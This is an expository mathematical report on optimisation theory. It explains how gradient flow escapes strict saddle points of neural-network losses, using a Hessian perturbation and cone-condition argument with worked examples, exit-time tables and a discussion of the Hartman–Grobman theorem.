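# How gradient flow escapes strict saddle points: the Hessian perturbation argument and what it implies for training

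## Gradient flow near a critical point: definitions and the quadratic case

To train a neural network is to adjust its parameters, the numerical weights on its connections, until it fits a set of training data. A loss function f measures the misfit. It takes the full list of weights x = (x₁, …, x_d) and returns one number, and lower is better. Large networks have billions of weights, so f is a function on a space of billions of dimensions. The standard way to lower it is gradient descent. The gradient ∇f(x) is the vector of partial derivatives of f, and it points in the direction in which f rises fastest. Gradient descent steps the other way, again and again:

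xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − η∇f(xₖ)

where η > 0 is the step size.

The loss of a neural network has saddle points as well as minima. At a saddle point the gradient is zero, but the loss curves upward along some directions and downward along others. Near such a point the gradient is small, so gradient descent takes small steps and training slows. From an unlucky start, gradient descent can even converge to the saddle and never reach a minimum. We can say fairly precisely how rare these starts are and how long gradient descent takes to escape from an ordinary one. The simplest way to do this is to replace the discrete steps with continuous motion, called gradient flow.

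### From gradient descent to gradient flow

Shrink the step size towards zero and take proportionally more steps, so that the elapsed time t = kη stays meaningful. In the limit gradient descent becomes gradient flow, the differential equation

x'(t) = −∇f(x(t)).

The weights now move along a smooth curve whose velocity is minus the gradient. Gradient descent is Euler's method for this equation. It follows the current velocity in a straight line for a time η, recomputes the velocity, and repeats. If f is twice continuously differentiable, exactly one trajectory passes through each point, and it continues for all time unless it diverges to infinity in finite time.

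Elkabetz and Cohen (2021), in *Continuous vs. Discrete Optimization of Deep Neural Networks*, used classical error bounds for Euler's method to show that how closely gradient descent follows gradient flow depends on the curvature of the loss along the path. On a strongly convex loss, one fixed step size keeps descent close to the flow indefinitely. Where the loss curves downward, the step size required by their worst-case bound shrinks exponentially with the time over which descent has to track the flow. In their experiments on simple networks, the discrepancy was smaller than in the worst case, and reducing the step size often changed the path only slightly. Much of deep-learning training, however, uses steps large enough to put it at the "edge of stability", where the sharpest curvature of the loss hovers around 2/η for step size η. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge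 of Stability* (2026) points out that no smooth flow of this kind approximates the path in that regime. Theorems about gradient flow therefore carry over most safely to training with small steps.

The flow has one property that makes it much easier to handle than the discrete method. By the chain rule,

d/dt f(x(t)) = ∇f(x(t)) · x'(t) = −‖∇f(x(t))‖².

The loss never rises, and it falls at a rate equal to the squared length of the gradient. Integrating from 0 to t gives

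∫₀ᵗ ‖∇f(x(s))‖² ds = f(x(0)) − f(x(t)).

Under gradient flow, the integral of ‖∇f‖² from time 0 to t equals the drop in loss, f(x(0)) − f(x(t)). If the loss cannot go below zero, as is true of most training losses, this drop is at most f(x(0)). The average of ‖∇f‖² up to time t is then at most f(x(0))/t, so a trajectory that runs long enough must pass through points where the gradient is arbitrarily small. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the distance travelled by time t is at most √(t·f(x(0))), so the trajectory cannot escape to infinity in finite time.

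The flow moves at speed ‖∇f‖, so it slows down wherever the gradient is small. This is a problem near a point that is not a minimum, but it does no harm near a minimum. Near a minimum, *Attention-based PCA* (2026) combines the identity E' = −‖∇f‖² with the lower bound ‖∇f‖ ≥ c√E, where E is the gap between the current loss and its limit. This gives E' ≤ −c²E, so the gap closes exponentially fast.

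### Critical points and the Hessian

A critical point of f is a point x* with ∇f(x*) = 0. A trajectory that starts at x* stays there. Because only one trajectory passes through each point, a trajectory that starts elsewhere cannot reach x* in finite time, though it may converge to x* as t goes to infinity.

The gradient is zero at every critical point, so telling them apart takes second derivatives. The Hessian of f is the d × d matrix of all second partial derivatives, and H will stand for its value at x*. Write u = x − x* for the displacement from the critical point. Taylor's theorem gives

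f(x* + u) = f(x*) + ½uᵀHu + terms of third order and higher.

H is symmetric, so it has d real eigenvalues, and we can choose its eigenvectors to be perpendicular to one another. H multiplies each eigenvector by its eigenvalue λ. Moving a distance s from x* along an eigenvector changes the loss by ½λs², up to higher-order terms, so the loss curves upward in that direction if λ is positive and downward if λ is negative.

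If every eigenvalue of the Hessian at x* is positive, x* is a local minimum; if every one is negative, it is a local maximum; if some are positive and some are negative, it is a saddle. *Escaping From Saddle Points* (Ge, Huang and colleagues, 2015) gives this classification and includes the case it leaves undecided, where no eigenvalue is negative but at least one is zero. For example, x⁴ and x³ both have second derivative zero at x = 0, but x⁴ has its minimum there, while x³ keeps decreasing to the left.

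A strict saddle is a critical point whose Hessian has at least one negative eigenvalue. Musat and Boumal (2025), in *Gradient descent avoids strict saddles with a simple line-search method too*, use this definition and note that it includes some local maxima. Achour, Hryniewicz and Westdickenberg (2025), in *Avoidance of non-strict saddle points by blow-up*, exclude maxima by defining a saddle as a critical point that is neither a minimum nor a maximum. This report uses the broader definition because a local maximum with negative curvature repels trajectories for the same reason a saddle does. A non-strict saddle is a critical point that is not a local minimum although its Hessian has no negative eigenvalue. For example, the origin is a non-strict saddle of x³, and Musat and Boumal observe that gradient descent with small steps converges to it from an interval of starting points.

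Very small networks can have both strict and non-strict saddles. Consider a network with one input, one output and two weights a and b in sequence, with no nonlinearity, trained to map 1 to 1. The squared-error loss is ½(ab − 1)². At a = b = 0 the gradient is zero, and the Hessian has eigenvalue −1 along the direction a = b and +1 along a = −b, so the origin is a strict saddle. The loss decreases from the origin along the negative direction, in which both weights grow together. With a third weight c in the chain, the loss becomes ½(abc − 1)², an example given by Achour and colleagues. Its expansion at the origin begins ½ − abc and has no quadratic term, so every eigenvalue of the Hessian is zero and the saddle is non-strict.

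A two-variable function that Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers*, take from an optimisation textbook shows the whole picture at once:

f(x, y) = ½x² + ¼y⁴ − ½y².

The loss f(x, y) = x²/2 + y⁴/4 − y²/2 has gradient (x, y³ − y), which vanishes at three points, (0, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The Hessian is diagonal, with entries 1 and 3y² − 1. At (0, ±1) the eigenvalues are 1 and 2, so both points are local minima, with loss −¼. At the origin the eigenvalues are 1 and −1, and the loss is 0. The origin is therefore a strict saddle. Near it, the loss rises in both directions along the x-axis and falls in both directions along the y-axis. A trajectory that starts on the x-axis stays there, because the y-component of the gradient is zero on that axis, and converges to the origin. From every other starting point, the flow converges to one of the two minima.

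### The exact solution on a quadratic saddle

Suppose now that the higher-order terms are absent, so that f(x* + u) = f(x*) + ½uᵀHu exactly. The gradient is then Hu and gradient flow becomes a linear equation, u' = −Hu. Choose perpendicular unit eigenvectors e₁, …, e_d of H with eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_d, and let cᵢ(t) be the coordinate of u(t) along eᵢ. In these coordinates the equation falls apart into d separate ones, cᵢ' = −λᵢcᵢ, each with the solution

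cᵢ(t) = cᵢ(0)e^(−λᵢt).

A coordinate with positive curvature shrinks exponentially, and one with zero curvature does not move. A coordinate with negative curvature λ = −γ grows as e^(γt), where γ is the escape rate. If H has several negative eigenvalues, γ₁ is the largest escape rate and γ₂ the next largest, so the γ₁ coordinate grows fastest.

Gradient descent on the same loss multiplies the coordinate cᵢ by 1 − ηλᵢ at every step. After k = t/η steps the total factor is (1 − ηλᵢ)^(t/η), which tends to the gradient flow factor e^(−λᵢt) as η goes to zero.

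It helps to split the displacement in two. Let p be the part of u along the eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues, the unstable component, and let q be the rest. On a quadratic saddle with a single negative eigenvalue, ‖p(t)‖ = ‖p(0)‖e^(γt), while q never grows. Draw a ball of radius r around the saddle and write δ for the initial size of the unstable component. It reaches r at the time T for which δe^(γT) = r, that is,

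T = (1/γ) log(r/δ),

with the natural logarithm. This is the exit time of the quadratic saddle. (Strictly, the trajectory crosses the boundary a moment earlier, since q also contributes to the distance, but where the other eigenvalues are positive q has usually shrunk to almost nothing by then.) With γ = 1, r = 0.3 and δ = 0.001, the ratio r/δ is 300 and T ≈ 5.7. A start a thousand times closer to the trapped line, with δ = 0.000001, needs only 6.9 more units of time. The escape rate matters more: with γ = 0.1 in place of 1, every exit time is ten times as long.

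Here is that first case in full, for the loss ½x² − ½y² and the starting point (0.2, 0.001):

| Time t | x | y | Loss relative to the saddle | Rate of fall ‖∇f‖² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.001 | 0.0200 | 0.0400 |
| 2.65 | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.0000 | 0.0004 |
| 4.00 | 0.004 | 0.055 | −0.0015 | 0.0030 |
| 5.70 | 0.001 | 0.300 | −0.0450 | 0.0900 |

The loss drops quickly at first as x shrinks, then plateaus. At t ≈ 2.65 the two coordinates are equal, the loss equals its value at the saddle, and it is falling a hundred times more slowly than at the start. Someone watching only the loss curve might conclude that training had finished. But y grows by a factor of e per unit of time throughout, and is at first too small to visibly affect the loss.

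Escape takes a long time because gradient flow moves slowly near the saddle. The trajectory in the table covers less than 0.5 in distance, but it spends about 2.5 of its 5.7 time units within 0.05 of the saddle. *Revisiting Normalized Gradient Descent* (Murray, Swenson and Kar, 2017) compares gradient flow on this same saddle with a version that divides the velocity by its length, and so follows the same paths at constant speed 1. No path inside the ball of radius r is longer than 2r, so the normalized flow leaves the ball by time 2r. Ordinary gradient flow has no such bound. T goes to infinity as δ goes to zero, so escape times can be arbitrarily long, even though each is finite.

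The formula has no finite value at δ = 0 because an unstable component that starts at exactly zero stays zero (0 · e^(γt) = 0). In two dimensions, these starting points form the x-axis. In d dimensions with one negative eigenvalue, they form a hyperplane of dimension d − 1. This hyperplane has zero volume, so a starting point drawn from a probability density has probability zero of lying on it. The starting point may still be close to the hyperplane, and T grows logarithmically as δ shrinks.

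### Where the analysis comes from

The main tool, the stable manifold theorem, comes from dynamical systems theory. It concerns a fixed point at which every direction either contracts or expands under the linear approximation. Near such a point, the states that converge to it form a smooth surface tangent to the contracting directions. Morrison, in *Local stable/unstable sets at a hyperbolic fixed point (set-level Hadamard–Perron)*, traces the theorem to Jacques Hadamard in 1901 and Oskar Perron in 1929. Pemantle (1990), in *Nonconvergence to Unstable Points in Urn Models and Stochastic Approximations*, studied a randomly moving particle whose nth step has size about 1/n and whose average motion follows a fixed vector field. The particle cannot converge to an unstable critical point of the corresponding flow if the noise pushes in enough directions. Ge and colleagues brought the subject to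 machine learning in 2015, when they named the strict saddle property and proved that gradient descent with added noise gets close to a local minimum in a polynomial number of steps. They applied this result to tensor decomposition, where the components of a solution can come in any order, a symmetry that alone creates exponentially many saddles. In 2016 Lee and colleagues used the stable manifold theorem to show that gradient descent avoids strict saddles without added noise, given a random start and a small constant step size. Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2017), in *First-order Methods Almost Always Avoid Saddle Points*, extended the result to mirror descent, block coordinate descent and other related methods, and Musat and Boumal have since covered a method that adapts its step size as it runs.

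### What the quadratic case leaves open

Unlike a quadratic function, the loss of a real network does not have the same Hessian everywhere. The usual way to bound the variation is to assume that the Hessian is Lipschitz with constant ρ, so that moving a distance s changes it by at most ρs in operator norm (the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector). The loss is then nearly quadratic close to the saddle. Whether the quadratic approximation is good enough depends on how the remaining terms affect a very small component along the unstable directions.

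In the two-valley function above they do little. Its flow satisfies x' = −x and y' = y − y³, which one can solve exactly, and the time for y to grow from 0.001 to 0.3 comes out at 5.75 instead of 5.70. But that function is unusually obliging, since its two coordinates never interact. Consider instead

g(x, y) = ½x² − ½y² + x²y,

which has the same Hessian at the origin. Now y' = y − x². From the same starting point, (0.2, 0.001), the quadratic approximation supplies an outward push of 0.001 in the y-direction, and the term that it ignores supplies −0.04, forty times as large and the opposite way. So y turns negative almost at once, and the trajectory leaves on the other side of the saddle, after about 3.2 units of time. The trapped starting points have moved as well. They no longer lie on the x-axis but close to the curve y = x²/3, which touches the axis only at the saddle.

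In this example, the exponential growth still occurs once x² has decayed. For a general loss in many dimensions, we cannot solve the equations explicitly, so we need a condition on the starting point and a radius for the ball that together ensure the remaining terms never outweigh the growth of p.

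## The Hessian perturbation argument, step by step

The quadratic approximation went wrong on ½x² − ½y² + x²y because the starting point's unstable component was too small to outweigh the neglected term. We can rule out such cases by requiring ‖q‖ ≤ ‖p‖ at the start, which is called the cone condition. In the plane, it describes two wedges around the unstable axis, and in three dimensions with one unstable direction, a double cone. Inside a small enough ball around the saddle, every trajectory that starts in the cone escapes.

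The precise statement is as follows. Let x* be a critical point of f whose Hessian H has at least one negative eigenvalue, and let −γ be the negative eigenvalue closest to zero. Suppose that on the ball of radius r around x* the Hessian of f is Lipschitz with constant ρ, and that ε = ρr/2 is smaller than γ/(2√2). Take a trajectory of gradient flow that starts inside the ball, away from x* itself, with ‖q(0)‖ ≤ ‖p(0)‖. The trajectory satisfies the cone condition for as long as it stays in the ball, its unstable component obeys

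‖p(t)‖ ≥ ‖p(0)‖e^((γ − √2ε)t),

and it leaves the ball at a time

T ≤ log(r/‖p(0)‖) / (γ − √2ε).

When ε = 0, this is the exit time of the quadratic saddle. The error in the quadratic approximation reduces the growth rate by at most √2ε.

The argument is standard in the theory of differential equations. *Lectures 28 and 29* (2021), from a course at the Chennai Mathematical Institute, gives it for a general vector field. That proof must first construct a norm in which the unstable part of the linear system grows from the first instant. Gradient flow does not need this step because the Hessian is symmetric, so its eigenvectors are orthogonal and the Euclidean norm works.

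### An exact equation for the displacement

Fix a displacement u and follow the gradient along the straight segment from x* to x* + u. At a fraction s of the way, the gradient is g(s) = ∇f(x* + su). The chain rule gives g'(s) = ∇²f(x* + su)u, and g(0) = 0 because x* is a critical point. Integrating from s = 0 to s = 1 gives

∇f(x* + u) = A(u)u, where A(u) = ∫₀¹ ∇²f(x* + su) ds.

A(u) is the Hessian averaged along the segment. Gradient flow is therefore exactly

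u' = −A(u)u.

This looks like the linear equation u' = −Hu of the quadratic case, but the matrix now changes as u moves. The Lipschitz condition limits the change. The point at fraction s lies at distance s‖u‖ from x*, so the Hessian there differs from H by at most ρs‖u‖. Averaging over s gives

‖A(u) − H‖ ≤ ∫₀¹ ρs‖u‖ ds = ρ‖u‖/2 ≤ ρr/2 = ε.

The function f = ½x² − ½y² + ax²y illustrates the identity. Its Hessian has diagonal entries 1 + 2ay and −1 and off-diagonal entries 2ax. Averaging it along the segment from the origin to u = (x, y) halves the linear terms, so A(u) has diagonal entries 1 + ay and −1 and off-diagonal entries ax. Multiplying A(u) by u gives (x + 2axy, −y + ax²), which is exactly the gradient of f.

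Dixit, Gürbüzbalaban and Bajwa (2020), in *Exit Time Analysis for Approximations of Gradient Descent Trajectories Around Saddle Points*, start from the same identity and bound. They point out that replacing A(u) with H ignores changes in the Hessian's eigenvalues and eigenvectors, which can both shift by an amount proportional to r inside a ball of radius r.

The shift in the eigenvectors is the more serious of the two. Suppose a linear equation u' = −A(t)u in the plane has a matrix A(t) whose eigenvalues are always 1 and −½ but whose eigenvectors rotate at one radian per unit of time. In axes that rotate with the eigenvectors, the equation has a constant matrix with rows (−1, 1) and (−1, ½). This matrix has trace −½ and determinant ½, so both its eigenvalues have negative real part and every solution spirals in to zero. There is always a direction of negative curvature, but no solution stays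 aligned with it long enough to escape. The proof therefore needs A(u) to stay close to one fixed matrix, which the bound ‖A(u) − H‖ ≤ ε ensures, because a negative eigenvalue everywhere in the ball would not be enough.

### How fast p and q can change

Write E = A(u) − H for the error, so that u' = −Hu − Eu and ‖Eu‖ ≤ ε‖u‖. Now take the dot product of this equation with p. Since p and q are perpendicular and H keeps them so, q drops out of every term except the error:

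½ d‖p‖²/dt = −pᵀHp − pᵀEu.

On the unstable directions every eigenvalue of H is −γ or lower, so −pᵀHp ≥ γ‖p‖². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the error term is at most ε‖p‖‖u‖ in size. The left side equals ‖p‖ times d‖p‖/dt, so dividing by ‖p‖ gives

d‖p‖/dt ≥ γ‖p‖ − ε‖u‖.

The same calculation with q gives ½ d‖q‖²/dt = −qᵀHq − qᵀEu. The eigenvalues on these directions are zero or positive, so −qᵀHq ≤ 0, and

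d‖q‖/dt ≤ ε‖u‖.

At worst, then, the error subtracts ε‖u‖ from the rate of change of ‖p‖ and adds ε‖u‖ to that of ‖q‖. These inequalities hold everywhere in the ball, but outside the cone ε‖u‖ may be far larger than γ‖p‖, in which case the inequality for p does not show that ‖p‖ grows.

### Why the flow stays in the cone

In the cone, ‖u‖² = ‖p‖² + ‖q‖² ≤ 2‖p‖², so ‖u‖ ≤ √2‖p‖. The error is then at most √2ε‖p‖, a fraction of ‖p‖.

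It remains to show that a trajectory cannot drift out of the cone while it is still in the ball. On the side of the cone, ‖q‖ = ‖p‖ and ‖u‖ = √2‖p‖. Subtracting the inequality for q from the one for p gives

d(‖p‖ − ‖q‖)/dt ≥ γ‖p‖ − 2ε‖u‖ = (γ − 2√2ε)‖p‖.

The right side is positive exactly when ε < γ/(2√2), which is where the hypothesis comes from. This requires p ≠ 0, which holds on the side of the cone because if p were zero there, q would be zero too and the trajectory would be at x*, which it cannot reach in finite time. So whenever the trajectory touches the side of the cone, ‖p‖ − ‖q‖ is increasing and the trajectory moves back inside. If it did get out through the side, there would be a last moment at which ‖p‖ − ‖q‖ was zero, with negative values just after it. The derivative at that moment could not be positive, which contradicts the inequality. The trajectory can therefore leave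 only through the sphere at distance r.

The constant is slightly stricter than necessary because it assumes that the worst errors in p and q can occur together. The two errors enter ½ d(‖p‖² − ‖q‖²)/dt through the term (p − q)ᵀEu. Since p and q are perpendicular, p − q has the same length as u, so this term is at most ε‖u‖². On the boundary of the cone, where ‖p‖ = ‖q‖, this bound equals 2ε‖p‖², so ε < γ/2 is enough to keep the trajectory inside.

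### The growth rate and the exit time

With the trajectory confined to the cone, the inequality for p becomes

d‖p‖/dt ≥ (γ − √2ε)‖p‖.

Dividing by ‖p‖ and integrating gives the exponential lower bound on ‖p(t)‖. While the trajectory is in the ball, ‖p‖ ≤ ‖u‖ ≤ r, so it cannot stay there past the time when ‖p(0)‖e^((γ − √2ε)t) equals r. Solving for t gives the bound on T. Since ε < γ/(2√2), the guaranteed growth rate is more than γ/2, so T is less than twice the exit time of the quadratic saddle.

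In terms of the radius, the hypothesis ε < γ/(2√2) is r < γ/(√2ρ), or about 0.71γ/ρ. The choice of radius inside that range is a trade between a larger ball and a better rate:

| Radius r, in units of γ/ρ | ε, in units of γ | Guaranteed growth rate | Bound on T relative to the quadratic saddle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.93γ | 1.08 times |
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.79γ | 1.27 times |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.65γ | 1.55 times |
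| 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.51γ | 1.98 times |

A percentage loss in the growth rate matters a lot when gradient flow starts very close to the saddle, because the trajectory then spends a long time growing at the reduced rate. For this reason, the escape-time proof in *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026) uses error bounds that vanish at the saddle. If the rate were off by a fixed amount, the predicted escape time would be off by a multiple of log(1/δ), where δ is the initial size of the escaping component.

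The cone argument can do the same at almost no cost. The bound ‖A(u) − H‖ ≤ ε is generous for most of the trip, since the true error at distance ‖u‖ is only ρ‖u‖/2. In the cone, ‖Eu‖ ≤ ρ‖u‖²/2 ≤ ρ‖p‖², so

d‖p‖/dt ≥ γ‖p‖ − ρ‖p‖².

This is the logistic equation, with an inequality sign, and it integrates exactly:

T ≤ (1/γ) [log(r/‖p(0)‖) + log((γ − ρ‖p(0)‖)/(γ − ρr))].

The first logarithm is the exit time of the quadratic saddle. The second stays below log(1/(1 − 1/√2)) ≈ 1.23 for every permitted radius, however close to the saddle the trajectory starts. Varying curvature can therefore delay the exit of a trajectory that starts in the cone by at most 1.23/γ. The simpler bound, with constant ε, needs only one number for the whole ball, and that number can be smaller than ρr/2 when the Hessian varies less over the ball than its Lipschitz constant allows.

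### What each hypothesis does

Continuity of the Hessian makes A(u) close to H near the saddle, and the Lipschitz constant only gives an explicit bound on the difference. If the Hessian is only continuous, then for any ε > 0 there is still a ball on which ‖A(u) − H‖ < ε, and the proof works unchanged, but without a formula for the radius. Hanche-Olsen (2007), in *Linearization at equilibrium points*, proves instability under this weaker assumption by using the difference of squares ½(‖p‖² − ‖q‖²) as a quantity that must increase. The proof also relies on continuity when it assumes that the trajectory never reaches x*.

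The negative eigenvalue supplies γ‖p‖, the only term in either inequality that drives escape. At the origin of the three-weight loss ½(abc − 1)², every eigenvalue of the Hessian is zero, so p is always zero and the argument does not apply.

Taking −γ to be the negative eigenvalue closest to zero is the cautious choice, since p may lie entirely along the slowest escaping direction, but it can make the permitted radius very small. If H has eigenvalues −1 and −0.01, then γ = 0.01 and the largest permitted radius is 0.0071/ρ. Hanche-Olsen's split can allow a larger radius by putting only the fastest-growing directions into the unstable component and everything else, including slower escaping directions, into the remainder. With γ₁ and γ₂ for the largest and next largest escape rates, the remainder can now grow at up to γ₂ even without the perturbation, and the condition for staying in the cone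 becomes ε < (γ₁ − γ₂)/(2√2). *Lectures 28 and 29* has this general form. In the example, the radius rises to 0.70/ρ and the guaranteed growth rate to more than 0.5. The cone is stricter, though, because the component along the eigenvalue −1 must be at least as long as everything else combined, including the part along −0.01.

The ball must be small because the negative curvature at x* may not persist farther away. For example, the one-dimensional loss −½γy² + ρ|y|³/6 has second derivative −γ + ρ|y|, which has Lipschitz constant ρ. The curvature changes sign at distance γ/ρ from the origin, and trajectories converge to a minimum at distance 2γ/ρ. No theorem of this kind could cover a ball of radius larger than 2γ/ρ, so the radius 0.71γ/ρ is within a factor of three of the best possible. The ratio γ/ρ is the natural unit of length near a saddle. *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently* (2017),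 which analyzes gradient descent with occasional random kicks, uses the same unit up to logarithmic factors, on the ground that γ and ρ cannot be combined into a length in any other way.

The argument still works when the Hessian has zero eigenvalues, because the proof uses only qᵀHq ≥ 0. Along a flat direction q does not shrink, but the cone condition already allows for that. This matters because flat directions arise easily in neural networks. For example, a weight attached to an input that is zero throughout the training data does not affect the loss, so it contributes a zero eigenvalue at every critical point. Dixit and colleagues assume that no eigenvalue at a critical point is close to zero, which rules out such a network. The cone argument also sets no upper limit on the positive eigenvalues. Strong upward curvature shrinks q faster, which helps gradient flow but causes trouble for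 gradient descent with finite steps.

A starting point in the cone can have a higher loss than the saddle. In the quadratic model with eigenvalues 10 and −1, the loss at (0.1, 0.1) is 0.045 higher than at the saddle. The flow still escapes, first lowering the loss by shrinking q.

### A check on the two-valley function

The Lipschitz bound on the Hessian perturbation is loose for ½x² + ¼y⁴ − ½y². At the origin γ = 1, and the only entry of the Hessian that varies is 3y² − 1. Averaging 3y² along the segment from the origin gives y², so the only non-zero entry of A(u) − H is y². In the ball of radius 0.3 this is at most 0.09, so we can take ε = 0.09. The third derivative 6y reaches 1.8 in this ball, so ρ = 1.8 and the Lipschitz formula gives a larger value, ρr/2 = 0.27. Both values are below 1/(2√2) ≈ 0.354, so the argument works with either.

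Start at (0.001, 0.001), on the side of the cone. As before, the quadratic approximation gives an exit time of 5.70, and y in fact reaches 0.3 at about 5.75, later by ½ log(1/0.91). The bound with ε = 0.09 is 5.70/(1 − 0.127) ≈ 6.54. For comparison, the logistic version with ρ = 1.8 gives 6.48, although it starts from the cruder Lipschitz constant. Moving the start closer to the saddle separates the two bounds:

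| Start (δ, δ) | Quadratic estimate | Exact exit time | Bound with constant ε = 0.09 | Logistic bound with ρ = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 10⁻³ | 5.70 | 5.75 | 6.54 | 6.48 |
| δ = 10⁻⁶ | 12.61 | 12.66 | 14.45 | 13.39 |
| δ = 10⁻⁹ | 19.52 | 19.57 | 22.37 | 20.30 |

The exact time exceeds the quadratic estimate by 0.05 in every row, because the quartic term affects the flow noticeably only in the last stretch before it leaves the ball. The bound with constant ε allows for that term along the whole path, and it exceeds the exact time by an amount that grows from 0.8 to 2.8. The logistic bound exceeds the exact time by 0.73 in every row.

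With ε = r², the theorem covers radii up to about 0.59. It could not extend beyond 1, because the minima of this function lie at distance 1 from the origin and a trajectory never leaves a ball of radius greater than 1.

### Why approximate linearity does not prove escape

There is a tempting shortcut. Near the saddle the flow is approximately u' = −Hu. The linear flow diverges whenever p(0) ≠ 0. Therefore the true flow diverges whenever p(0) ≠ 0. The first two statements are correct and the conclusion is false, as the family

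f = ½x² − ½y² + ax²y

shows. Its flow is x' = −x − 2axy and y' = y − ax². Look for a curve y = cx² that the flow follows into the saddle. Near the origin x' ≈ −x, so on such a curve y' = 2cx·x' ≈ −2cx². The second equation gives y' = (c − a)x². The two agree when −2c = c − a, so c = a/3. Starts on the curve y ≈ (a/3)x² (the next term is −4a³x⁴/45) converge to the saddle. With a positive, every one of them except the saddle itself has a positive unstable component, and the shortcut would have it leaving upward.

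Courses on differential equations often make the point with a simpler system. *Linearisation and equilibria*, a set of notes from the University of Manchester, uses x' = −x, y' = y + x². Here x = x₀e^(−t), and solving for y gives

y(t) = (y₀ + x₀²/3)e^t − (x₀²/3)e^(−2t),

which tends to zero only if y₀ = −x₀²/3. The Caltech notes *Nonlinear Systems* perturb a saddle by a cubic term instead, and the converging starts then form a cubic curve. Neither system is the gradient flow of any loss, since a gradient flow must have a symmetric matrix of derivatives. The term −2axy in the equation for x restores the symmetry in the family above, so the difficulty is not peculiar to flows that come from outside optimisation.

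Now set a = 0.3 and start at (0.5, 0.01). The trapped curve has height 0.0249 at x = 0.5, so the start lies below it and the trajectory leaves downward, whereas in the linear model it leaves upward. As in the earlier example, the neglected term (−0.075) outweighs the linear term in dy/dt (0.01). Within 0.2 units of time y has changed sign, and it reaches −0.5 at about t = 3.5.

The cone condition fails here because ‖q‖ is fifty times ‖p‖. The Hessian-Lipschitz constant of this function is 4a/√3, or about 0.69, so the theorem allows balls of radius up to 1.02, and the start is well inside that radius. The neglected part of the gradient has a length of 0.075, against about 0.5 for the linear part. This is a relative error of 15 per cent, but measured against p it is 750 per cent.

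So the proof must control the error relative to p, not just relative to u. The same issue arises in analyzing discrete algorithms. *Escape saddle points by a simple gradient-descent based algorithm* (2021) bounds the deviation from the quadratic model by a fixed small fraction of the iterate's length. To bound the growth along the directions of negative curvature, the proof must then divide that deviation by the length of the iterate's component in those directions. If that component is a tiny share of the iterate, the quotient is large and the growth estimate is useless.

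A trajectory that starts outside the cone can still enter it. On the trajectory from (0.5, 0.01), x shrinks roughly as 0.5e^(−t) while y turns negative and grows in magnitude. At about t = 1.76 both coordinates have absolute value 0.086, and the trajectory enters the cone on the lower side. The theorem applies from then on, and for r = 0.5 it bounds the remaining escape time by 2.3. The trajectory takes about 1.75.

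The number 1 in the condition ‖q‖ ≤ ‖p‖ is a convenience, and a wider cone works in a smaller ball. Repeating the calculation on the side of the cone ‖q‖ ≤ K‖p‖ gives the requirement

ε < Kγ / ((1 + K)√(1 + K²)),

which is γ/(2√2) at K = 1 and close to γ/K when K is large. For the start (0.5, 0.01), K = 50, and the permitted radius with a = 0.3 is about 0.057. Slide the start in along the same straight line to (0.05, 0.001) and it falls inside that ball. The trapped curve has height only 0.00025 there, well below the start, and the trajectory leaves upward as the linear model predicts. The same holds for any straight line into the saddle that has some unstable component: close enough in, every start on it escapes. Trapped starts can therefore approach the saddle only along paths that flatten out against the directions of q, as the curve y ≈ (a/3)x² does.

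Dixit and colleagues state the requirement as a threshold. For a trajectory that enters a ball of radius r, with a single negative eigenvalue, the neglected term pushes p back at a rate of at most ρr²/2. The unstable component therefore grows from the outset if γ‖p(0)‖ > ρr²/2. Their version, for gradient descent, uses a slightly stronger condition to keep a fixed fraction of the growth rate. For small r, far more starting points meet the threshold than lie in the cone, since the threshold shrinks like r² and the cone on the sphere requires ‖p‖ ≥ r/√2. At r = 0.5 in the example, the threshold is 0.087, about three and a half times the height of the trapped curve. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Dixit and colleagues construct a trajectory that leaves quickly even though its unstable component does not grow steadily, and the trajectory starting at (0.5, 0.01) behaves the same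 way. For sharper estimates, they expand the Hessian's eigenvectors around their values at the saddle.

Trajectories that never enter the cone need a different argument. In *A non-autonomous center-stable set theorem for saddle avoidance in optimization*, Muşat and Boumal (2026) measure the unstable component from a curved surface through the saddle instead of from the flat subspace p = 0. They show that this distance grows at every step unless it is exactly zero.

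### The Hartman–Grobman theorem

The Hartman–Grobman theorem, which D. M. Grobman and Philip Hartman proved independently around 1960, makes "approximately linear" precise when H has no zero eigenvalue. In that case, there is a continuous map h, with a continuous inverse, from a neighbourhood of 0 to a neighbourhood of x* that carries trajectories of u' = −Hu to trajectories of the true flow. That is, x(t) = h(e^(−Ht)u₀) solves the gradient flow equation for as long as the linear solution e^(−Ht)u₀ stays in the neighbourhood of 0.

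For the system x' = −x, y' = y + x², one such change of coordinates is Y = y + x²/3. Then Y' = y + x² − 2x²/3 = Y, so the system is exactly linear in the coordinates (x, Y). The trapped starting points are those with Y = 0, which form the curve y = −x²/3. The theorem thus repairs the shortcut by showing that the true flow behaves like the linear one in curved coordinates, and "zero unstable component" has to refer to those coordinates.

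The theorem gives a more complete picture than the cone argument because it covers every trajectory near the saddle, including the trapped ones. It is less useful for proving escape. Hanche-Olsen calls it the wrong tool for deciding instability because it does not apply when a point has a zero eigenvalue, even if the point also has an escaping direction. The linear terms do not determine the detailed behaviour near such a point.

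The theorem also loses information about exit times, because a merely continuous change of coordinates can distort distances badly. Under Y = y², the flow y' = y on the positive half-line becomes Y' = 2Y, which doubles the escape rate. The Hartman–Grobman map leads to the flow's own linearisation, so the rates in the exponentials agree, but the starting distance may change from δ to something like δ^α with α different from 1. Since exit times depend on log(1/δ), this multiplies the estimate by a constant factor. Exponents close to 1 are available, but the theorem supplies neither a radius for the neighbourhood nor constants for the exit time. A smoother map would fix the distortion, but in general none exists. The lecture notes *Stable Manifold Theorem* (1999) cite a counterexample of Hartman's in which no continuously differentiable change of coordinates linearises the flow.

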